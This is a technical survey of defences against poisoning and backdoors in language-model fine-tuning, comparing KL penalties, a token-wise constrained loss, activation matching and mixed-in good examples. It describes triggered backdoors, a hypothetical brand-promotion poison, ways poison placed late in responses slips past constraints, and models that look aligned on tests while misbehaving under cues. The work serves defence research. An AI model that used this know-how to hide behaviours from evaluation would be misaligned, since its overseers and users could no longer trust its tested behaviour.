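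The same $\lambda$ can also give the penalty a different weight in different programs. One program might average the penalty over tokens, while another sums it over the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, the second penalty is a hundred times as large. A developer can't safely copy a value from a paper without checking how both parts of the loss were scaled.

### Where to measure the penalty

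Riemer et al. and Kaczér et al. both compute the penalty on the training data, so it also applies to the poisoned examples, including any that contain a trigger. The calculations above use the same setup.

Some poisoning does the most harm on inputs unlike the training examples, as in emergent misalignment. Penalizing divergence from the reference model on the training data helps in these cases only if it also keeps the model close to the reference on other inputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) suggests that it can, finding that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its other abilities. In a small network, the same relationship held for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

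*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea in a more realistic setting and got mixed results. On one dataset, divergence correlated moderately with forgetting. On another, made up of biomedical questions, divergence often correlated negatively with forgetting how to follow instructions. Each correlation used only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the link, but enough to doubt that it always holds.

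A developer could instead compute the penalty on a separate set of trusted prompts. Researchers already do this in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a KL penalty on a "retain set", which keeps general behaviour close to the original while another part of the loss changes the responses to be forgotten. The penalty excludes those responses because the developer wants them to change. When the training data is poisoned, the same arrangement also lets training change the model's responses to triggered prompts.

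In the one-decision model, a penalty on clean prompts does not weaken a backdoor. The "lighthouse" questions form their own group, to which no penalty applies, so the probability of the bad response goes to 1 for any value of $\lambda$. The backdoored assistant also makes a few recommendations on ordinary coffee questions, but even at $\lambda = 10$ the penalty for these would add only 0.04 to its loss, compared with about 32 for the broadly damaged assistant.

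Clean, trusted prompts restrain trigger-free poisoning if they cover the poisoned subject. Suppose coffee questions make up 10% of the training data but only 1% of the trusted prompts. The penalty on coffee is then a tenth as strong as it would be with matching shares, so $\lambda = 1$ works like $\lambda = 0.1$ and the seller's success rate falls only from 10% to 9%. If the trusted prompts never mention coffee, the penalty does not directly restrain the poison, much as it would not if the poison relied on a secret code word missing from those prompts.

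An experiment that ran the matching in the opposite direction supports this distinction. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but received no gradient towards the hidden behaviour, because the prompts contained no triggers. For all eight backdoored suspects, the gap between the two models remained much larger on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues note that a behaviour with no narrow condition would not leave this gap, because it would appear on the ordinary prompts and the clean model would learn it too.

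The separation isn't perfect in a real network. In another test, Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and added an activation penalty on prompts that did not meet this condition, some of which came close to it. The penalty reduced the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor fired from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the penalty's strength and the mix of prompts. Prompts that nearly match a trigger probably activate some of the same internal features, so a penalty on them can also weaken the backdoor. The test covered one backdoor, and the researchers could choose near-matches on purpose because they knew its trigger, which a developer may not.

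A penalty on clean prompts could also make the model's bad behavior depend on a cue when it otherwise wouldn't. If the trusted prompts differ from the poisoned ones, perhaps in format, the model can satisfy both parts of the loss by behaving well on the trusted format and badly on the poisoned one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found something similar with three other remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, further training on good examples, and inoculation prompts. With all three, a model could look well behaved in standard tests but remain broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues. The study did not test a KL penalty, but a penalty measured only on trusted prompts leaves the same outcome possible.

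### The cost to useful learning

These formulas apply equally to harmful and harmless responses. If a developer wants the model to learn a response that the reference almost never gives, $\rho$ is 1, $r$ is near zero, and the penalty limits that learning as much as it would for a backdoor.

Kaczér and colleagues showed this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings. A plus sign, for example, might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30% to 38% of these problems. With a KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, it solved 0% to 1%, no better than before training. But the same model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, under the penalty. Its score rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

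The difference may come from how confident the reference model was in its original answers. The altered arithmetic contradicts answers it was very confident in, while the Faroese answers came from passages in the prompt, and the model already knew how to copy from a passage. A jailbreak or a malicious command is more like the altered arithmetic, which helps the defence. But the developer's own data may also contradict the reference model's confident answers, for example by teaching a new policy on which requests to refuse.

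Riemer and colleagues measured the trade-off on five writing tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They trained adapters for four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples per task. They put the fine-tuned model first in the divergence. The table gives the average change, in points, on general benchmarks and on new examples of the task.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
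|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Compared with no penalty, the weakest penalty nearly halved the damage to general abilities, and the models learned the new tasks slightly better, perhaps because it made them less likely to fit accidental details of the examples. A weight of 0.1 eliminated the damage but also prevented most of the learning. A developer who chose the weight for its effect on the new task would pick 0.001, but these experiments used no poisoned data, so they don't show whether such a light penalty would stop an attack.

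## A token-by-token constraint tested on triggered and untriggered attacks

A plain KL penalty has the same weight at every position in a response. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed a loss whose constraint varies in strength by position, so it can keep the opening of a response close to the reference model and leave the rest almost unconstrained. They tested it on attacks with and without a trigger.

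### The loss and its gradient

For one training response $y$ to an instruction $x$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer chooses a value of $\beta_t$ for each position, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference model at that position. The form of the loss comes partly from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, but this loss needs only the ordinary training responses.

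Let $\Delta_t$ be the reference model's log-probability of the training token minus the trained model's. Each term of the loss is then $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t})$. When $\beta_t$ is small, this is close to $\Delta_t$ plus a constant. The reference model's log-probability is also constant, so the term is approximately the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$, plus a constant.

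When $\beta_t$ is large, the term approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, which is zero if the trained model gives the token at least as much probability as the reference does. Qi and colleagues prove that minimising this limit makes the two models' probabilities equal, provided that every possible token sometimes comes next in the data. Since probabilities add up to 1, one token can't gain probability without another losing it. Poisoned data can break the proof's condition, because the attacker's answer may be the only one that ever follows a trigger.

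Differentiating a term with respect to $\Delta_t$ gives $2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$, so the gradient is

$$-\,w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight $w_t$. At the first step the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t$ is zero and the weight is 1. If the token's log-probability then rises by 3, which makes the token about twenty times as likely, the weight falls to 0.005 at $\beta_t = 2$ but only to 0.85 at $\beta_t = 0.1$. If training instead makes the token less likely, the weight rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2.

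Since the weight never becomes negative, the loss can stop pushing a poisoned token up but can't pull it back down, as a KL penalty would. If each step raises the token's log-probability in proportion to the weight, a twentyfold rise takes about 34 times as long at $\beta_t = 2$ as in ordinary training. A 400-fold rise takes about 6,800 times as long. (The real delay may be shorter, because AdamW, the training algorithm Qi and colleagues used, partly compensates for small gradients.)

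The one-decision model shows what this means for the two kinds of poisoning. With a share $\rho$ of bad responses, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{w_{\text{bad}}}{w_{\text{good}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{bad}}$ and $w_{\text{good}}$ are the gradient weights for the bad and good responses. If the reference recommends Norvale one time in a thousand, the fully trained assistant recommends it with these probabilities:

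| $\beta$ | Weight after a twentyfold rise | With the code word ($\rho = 1$) | Without a code word ($\rho = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

A large $\beta$ permanently limits the poison's effect when ordinary examples counteract it. When none do, as in an attack triggered by a code word, the loss only delays the effect, though the delay can be far longer than any realistic training run.

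### Why the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens most, so they expected that limiting this change would preserve its refusals.

Matching the reference later in a response gives less protection, because the reference itself is unsafe there. When the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the unmodified model went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

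Much of the damage from harmless fine-tuning also occurs in the first tokens of a response. A chat model often begins with a polite phrase, but the answers in a task dataset start directly, so the first tokens produce large gradients. Ten steps of training on database queries raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 13.6%. Several hundred more steps raised it only to 14.9%.

### Results with and without a trigger

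The triggered attack used 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 that contained a three-word trigger and had harmful answers. The untriggered attack used only 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. A third attack, also without a trigger, used 100 examples to teach the model that it was an assistant that always obeys. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, both now old, three times on each dataset. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests and counted only responses that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.

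| Attack | Llama, standard training | Llama, constrained | Gemma, standard training | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Triggered, trigger absent | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Untriggered harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Untriggered "always obey" examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |

On Llama, the constraint lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 80 percentage points for the triggered attack and by 84 for the attack with untriggered harmful examples. On Gemma, it lowered ASR by about 80 points for each. Clean ASR, measured on prompts without the trigger, also fell, so the constraint didn't turn the backdoor into general misbehaviour.

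Under the constraint, the triggered attack on Llama succeeded 10.9% of the time and the untriggered one 4.6%. This is weak evidence that triggers help attacks resist the constraint, because the result depends on how the learning rate is set at the start of training. The constrained runs began with ten warm-up steps, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Without warm-up, the untriggered attack succeeded more often than the triggered one, 29.1% of the time against 9.7%.

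Warm-up matters because the weight is 1 at the start, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If those steps are large, they can undo the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. Training on the triggered dataset may have been less affected because half its examples were refusals, which counteract the harmful answers during the first steps.

The standard runs in the table had no warm-up, so part of the difference could come from warm-up alone. Warm-up explains very little of the difference for the two main attacks, where standard training with warm-up still gave 80.5% with the trigger and 89.4% for the untriggered harmful examples. But it cut the "always obey" attack from 79.5% to 44.8%, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement on that attack.

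The two attacks also don't test the contrast between $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, because the untriggered dataset contained only harmful answers, so $\rho$ was 1 in both attacks. The experiment measured whether the constraint delayed learning for longer than the training lasted. Training on the 100 harmful examples lasted 25 passes, or at most 50 steps.

### The cost on ordinary tasks

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on three harmless tasks. For Gemma, the constraint changed the scores by less than a point. For Llama, it lowered the score for summarising conversations from 51.7 to 50.1 and the score for writing database queries from 99.1 to 98.5. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Llama had scored 25.5% before fine-tuning, so the constraint reduced its improvement by about a quarter.

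On harmless data, nearly all the improvement from constrained training came from the warm-up. After standard training on the conversation summaries, Llama gave harmful responses to 23.4% of the test requests, compared with 3.2% after constrained training with warm-up. The rate was 3.8% after standard training with warm-up and 23.1% after constrained training without it.

A comparison with uniform values of $\beta$ in Llama shows why the strength has to vary by position:

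| $\beta$ | ASR, triggered | ASR, untriggered harmful examples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.9% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 74.4% | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 24.3% | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 1.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 10.9% | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Setting $\beta$ to 2 everywhere stopped both attacks but left the model far worse at mathematics than before training, so it did more than block learning. This may be because the loss constrains only the probability of the token in the training data and does not directly limit how the remaining probability shifts among other tokens.

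### Tests on newer models

Later studies have used the constraint as a baseline for their own defences, and generally find that it helps, but less than it did in 2024. The earliest, *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a version of Gemma 2 9B whose extra safety training had taught it to retract unsafe text. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples under the constraint, the model's ASR was 5.3%.

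*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the original $\beta$ values and the same 100 harmful examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mixed 500 harmful examples with 4,500 mathematics problems. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) mixed 100 harmful examples with 900 film reviews to classify. Its triggered version had 50 harmful answers with the trigger and 50 refusals without it. The studies used different test requests and different judges, so the useful comparison is between the two rates in each row.

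| Study | Model | Attack | Standard training | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Untriggered | 87.8% | 25.2% |
| An and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Untriggered | 91.5% | 10.1% |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Untriggered | 95.1% | 21.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Triggered | 65.7% | 16.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Untriggered | 67.8% | 25.9% |
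| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Untriggered | 68.7% | 24.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Untriggered | 71.3% | 10.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Untriggered | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Untriggered | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Untriggered | 89.5% | 26.5% |

An and colleagues trained the model in the first row without warm-up, so that row doesn't show a failure to reproduce the 2024 result. When they added warm-up, the rate fell from 25.2% to 6.1%, close to the original 4.6%.

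Only Lu and colleagues compared a conventional triggered attack with an untriggered one. The triggered attack was the weaker of the two under the constraint, but its dataset had half as many harmful answers. In another run, with 50 untriggered harmful examples, ASR was 67.9% under standard training and 21.5% under the constraint. The 21.5% is much closer to the triggered result, and the refusals in the triggered dataset may explain the remaining difference. Together with the 2024 results, these findings give no consistent evidence that a trigger helps an attack remain effective under the constraint.

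The constraint may protect less when there is more harmful data or training lasts longer. Lu and colleagues also attacked Gemma-1.1-7B, one of the two models from 2024, with 10% harmful data. With the constraint, the harmful response rate was 31.4%, compared with the 1.9% that Qi and colleagues had measured. Training lasted about 625 steps instead of at most 50, and a loss that mainly delays learning would be expected to protect less over a longer run. But Lu and colleagues also trained adapters instead of all the weights, used another judge and gave no $\beta$ values, so the number of steps may not be the cause. When An and colleagues trained on the unsafe part of a set of 30,000 examples, ASR was 38% to 48% under the constraint and 63% to 65% under standard training.

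How well the constraint appears to work on a model can depend on the test requests. Wang and colleagues measured the 10.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. On HarmBench, another such benchmark, the same constrained model's ASR was 80.0%, compared with 94.5% under standard training.

That model also did not improve at mathematics under the constraint. Its GSM8K accuracy was 56.6% before training, 56.0% after constrained training and 81.7% after standard training. But in the same study the constraint slightly raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so its effect on a new model's accuracy is hard to predict.

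Lu and colleagues found that scores fell by about 1.5 points on two classification tasks. They suggest that the constraint hinders tasks with very short answers, where the opening is the whole answer. The largest drop was on open-ended instructions, where the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 43.9% to 33.6%, though that test had only 105 questions.

### Poison later in the response

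All these studies measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, which usually requires a change in the first few words of its response. Much other poisoning can work without changing those words. The Norvale seller's responses could open like any coffee advice and name the brand in the third sentence, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1. After the brand name had become twenty times as likely, its tokens would still have 85% of their ordinary gradient. The constraint would be just as weak on a slanted remark late in an answer about a politician, or an extra line at the end of a program. It might well limit AutoPoison's over-refusal attack, though, since refusals begin with the first words.

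Setting $\beta = 0.1$ at every token did little on its own, leaving the untriggered attack's success rate at 86.2%, almost the same as with standard training. Later attacks that did not depend on changing the model's opening words often got past the constraint, with success rates of about 80% in some tests by Sel et al. and An et al.

An and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the protected tokens by their content instead of their position. Their loss uses a second reference model, which they made unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful answers. With the very small $\beta$ they chose (0.001), their formula gives each token's gradient a weight of approximately

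$$w \approx \min\left(1,\; \frac{2\,\pi_{\text{safe}}}{\pi_{\text{safe}}+\pi_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ and $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities the two reference models give the token. If they are 0.01 and 0.5, the weight is about 0.04. It is that low from the first step, which probably explains why warm-up made no difference to the result. On the 100 harmful examples, ASR was 1.8% to 3.9% across the three models.

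This removes the dependence on position, but the method still depends on the kind of harm. An and colleagues warn that it may miss harms the unsafe model never learned. Training a model on harmful answers should not make it more likely to name Norvale, so both references would give the brand about the same probability and the weight would stay near 1. Wang and colleagues match the reference on about 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot", at every position in the response. With their loss, Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.9% on GSM8K and its HarmBench ASR fell to 29.5%, but the protected tokens do not include brand names.

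Lu and colleagues penalise changes in the model's final-layer activations at the end of each of eight harmful requests of their own, and leave the training responses unconstrained. In their test on Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful response rate with the trigger fell from 65.7% to 4.7%, although the one-decision model predicts no effect on a backdoor because none of the eight requests contained the trigger. The trigger was one short word at the end of a request, so triggered requests were nearly the same as the eight trusted ones, and in a real network the penalty's effect apparently carried over to them. Unlike the penalty in the Harry Potter experiment, this one required no knowledge of the trigger, only that the attack concerned harmful requests.

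## Matching penalties against harm that needs no trigger

Most tests of the token-by-token constraint measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. Poisoning without a trigger can also spoil a model's answers to harmless questions. The best evidence on whether a matching penalty prevents this comes from research on emergent misalignment.

### Taught behaviour and spread

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned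 answers after fine-tuning was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters as well as their content. *Conditional misalignment* later found that a model trained on requested insecure code did misbehave when the test questions, like the training prompts, mentioned an educational purpose, so the request did not fully prevent the effect. Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, because the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests.

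These experiments can test trigger-free poisoning because they separately measure the taught behaviour (bad answers in the domain of the training data) and the spread (bad answers elsewhere). The Norvale seller cares only about the taught behaviour, while a saboteur might plant bad medical advice purely for the spread. A defence can therefore work against one attacker and fail against the other.

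Most of these experiments resemble poisoning only imperfectly because their training sets are entirely bad, but smaller shares of bad data can also do damage. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became markedly less safe and less accurate when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the spread of misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect data. It also found that bad answers written by people, unlike synthetic ones, caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

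### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of defences. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two open-weight models from 2024, with one pass through 5,400 harmful examples. The four datasets were the insecure code from Betley and colleagues and subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security.

They measured the spread with eight open-ended questions from the original study, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. To measure the taught behaviour, they used the same judge to score answers to 30 held-out questions from each dataset. The table shows the share of misaligned responses with plain fine-tuning and with a KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$.

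| Model | Harmful data | General questions, plain | General questions, KL | Taught domain, plain | Taught domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| 7B | Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| 7B | Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| 7B | Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |
| 32B | Code | 4.18% | 0.00% | 56.67% | 23.15% |
| 32B | Legal | 40.83% | 5.83% | 31.33% | 7.67% |
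| 32B | Medical | 35.42% | 2.50% | 64.33% | 37.67% |
| 32B | Security | 40.83% | 2.92% | 25.33% | 6.33% |

The penalty cut the spread by at least 86% in every row, but it cut the taught behaviour by only 31% to 76%. More than a third of the medical answers were still harmful, so the penalty gives poor protection against an attacker who wants those answers, as the attacker in AutoPoison wants brand mentions.

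The figures for the taught domain probably understate the penalty's effect, because an incoherent response never counts as misaligned. The 7B model gave incoherent answers to 43.7% of security questions without the penalty and 2.9% with it. A model trained on good security answers was incoherent only 0.2% of the time, so the incoherence seems to come from the bad data. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share fell from about 30% to 7%, a drop of 77% rather than the 61% in the table.

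Each score comes from a single run, and a second table in the paper lists slightly different numbers for the legal model under the same penalty (2.96% and 9.20%). Gaps of about a point therefore mean little. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the judging with GPT-4o, the methods ranked in the same order, but their absolute scores changed.

Eight questions also provide only weak evidence about general behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with nearly the same rate on the original questions could misbehave in very different ways. A fall from 20% to 2% on the original eight questions is good evidence that the penalty has a large effect, but it may have less effect on behaviours that those questions rarely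 bring out.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Kaczér and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the four datasets, the 7B model's rates were:

| $\lambda$ | General questions | Taught domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The matching penalty reduces the spread before it reduces the taught behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the spread has fallen by 43%, while the taught behaviour has hardly changed. At 0.3, both are almost gone, and the taught behaviour is not far above the original model's 1.3%.

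This seems odd because the penalty applies only to the harmful training examples, not to general questions. General questions may resemble the training data so little that their answers change only when training strongly shifts the features the two share. A penalty that weakens this shift would then eliminate the effects on general questions before the effects on questions closer to the training data. No one has tested this explanation directly.

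The one-decision model again underestimates the penalty's effect. Given these average rates, it predicts that more than half of the taught behaviour would survive at $\lambda = 0.3$, with the divergence taken in either direction, but only about an eighth did.

Two other studies found a similar trade-off. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried KL weights from 0.01 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six domains of bad advice or vulnerable code, and the taught behaviour declined along with the spread. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a Qwen model gave misaligned responses 26.3% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and 3.6% at a weight of 5. Its accuracy on the intended task was 0.7 points below plain fine-tuning at the lower weight and 12.3 points below at the higher. That experiment needed far larger weights than the Qwen2.5 experiments, which is another reason not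 to copy $\lambda$ from a paper.

### Why matching activations did nothing

The penalty on activations failed. Even with this penalty at its largest weight, the 7B model's rates on general questions were 3.6% for code, 26.8% for legal, 20.2% for medical and 24.4% for security, about the same as with no penalty. The taught behaviour did not change either.

Kaczér and colleagues don't explain this, so the following reasons are conjecture. The simplest is that the penalty was too weak. They tried weights from 0.01 to 1, and neither the spread nor the taught behaviour changed. A strong penalty, even on the wrong activations, should have affected at least one of them.

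The penalty may also have been too diffuse, because it adds up changes in every direction of the activations when only a few directions may matter for misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu offer the best evidence for this. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Artificially strengthening or weakening these features made the original model misbehave, and doing the opposite repaired a misaligned model. They then penalised only these features for moving in the harmful direction. Misalignment on general questions fell from 40% to 21% at a moderate weight and to 2.8% at a very high one, though at that weight 12% of the responses were incoherent. Penalising 20 random features did not help, and penalising the 20 that had changed most during fine-tuning helped only partly, so even large changes in activations can be irrelevant to misalignment.

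A third possibility is that the model adapted in the layers that the penalty skipped, since Kaczér and colleagues compared only every fifth layer. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues matched every hidden layer, using a separate set of good examples instead of the training data. They found the method promising in an experiment on sycophancy, where a small model had learned to agree with users' wrong answers. Their results varied a lot between runs, but they are a reason not to dismiss activation matching entirely.

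### What else the penalty blocks

The penalty weight that nearly removed the spread, $\lambda = 0.1$, also kept the 7B model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, but the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese. The penalty did not hurt arithmetic with the usual operators, where the model scored 48.2% with it and 37.0% without it.

If a provider applied the penalty to all its customers' fine-tuning jobs, some customers would be badly disappointed and others not at all, and it would be hard to predict which.

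No penalty weight in the sweep both stopped the taught harm and was known to leave unusual tasks learnable. The taught behaviour was still at 19% at a weight that already made the redefined arithmetic impossible to learn.

### Good examples in the training mix

The other defences did not compare the model with a reference during training. The simplest was to mix good examples into the harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%, or about 270 examples, from a public set of harmless requests and answers.

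Their best version chose the examples instead of drawing them at random. For each candidate $d$, they computed the average loss per token under an aligned model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)$, and under models they had deliberately made misaligned, $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d)$. They ranked the candidates by

$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

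where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the good answer much more surprising than an aligned one does. They also dropped refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. The misaligned models came from the other three domains, so the selection never used the dataset under test.

Here are the 7B averages for all the methods:

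| Method | General questions | Taught domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Selected good examples, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |

Preventive steering adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the model's activations during training, so that the updates push the weights less toward that behaviour.

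Mixing in selected good examples cut the spread by 94% on average across the datasets, and the model learned the redefined arithmetic as well as with plain fine-tuning. In the 32B model, 5% of selected data cut the spread by about 86%, and 50% cut it by 98%. Kaczér and colleagues recommend this method, partly because it leaves the taught behaviour intact. They have in mind a company that sells fine-tuning and wants customers to be able to teach a model any narrow behaviour. A defender against poisoning wants to suppress the behaviour the attacker taught, which mixing in good examples leaves intact. The KL penalty and preventive steering do suppress it, though Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback. The KL penalty left less of the taught behaviour than steering in the 7B model, but steering left less in the 32B model, with an average of 13.1% against 18.7%.

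The one-decision model explains the pattern fairly well. General questions and medical questions, for example, form two groups. Almost all the good examples are in the general group, where they outweigh any influence from the medical data. In the medical group every example is still bad, so $\rho$ stays at 1 and the subject works much like a trigger.

*Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned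 answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

A KL penalty on the training data might leave less cue-dependent misalignment, since it acts on the prompts that contain the cues. That would fit the halved rate in the taught domain. But Kaczér and colleagues pool three question formats in their scores, so we can't tell whether the remaining misalignment depended on a cue.

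Azarbal and colleagues had less success with mixing. When they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice mixed with about 300 good examples, general alignment got slightly worse. Giving the good examples more weight helped, but it weakened the taught behaviour, which they too wanted to keep. Using the same examples to compute a KL penalty gave a better trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues added about as many examples, so the number of examples can't explain the different results.

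Limited variety may explain some of the difference, since the good set had only 221 distinct examples and a more diverse one worked better. The scoring also differed. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, which would have caught mild lapses that a threshold of 30 ignores. The source of the answers is probably not the main reason, even though a KL penalty acts like extra examples answered by the reference model. When Kaczér and colleagues had the original 7B model write the good answers, the spread at 5% was 2.4%, close to the 2.2% for ordinary random examples.

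The good examples also have to cover the same topic as the harmful ones. In the sycophancy experiment, the model learned the harmful habit from problems about greatest common divisors, and only good examples about greatest common divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to such problems. A penalty on trusted prompts has the same limit.

Some of the apparent success of good examples may come from surface features. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the result. The content of the examples can also matter. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) interleaved a model's reports about itself with data that had made GPT-4.1 misaligned, and the reports worked better than ordinary harmless instructions.

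### Training for longer, or without the penalty

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the spread. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise that work, a model needs smaller changes to its weights to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned on only one subject, and the general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty suppresses the spread, but it returns after a little more training without the penalty. The penalty apparently keeps the model at a narrow solution that it would move away from under ordinary training. A developer who trained with the penalty and later reused the same data without it could quickly lose the benefit.

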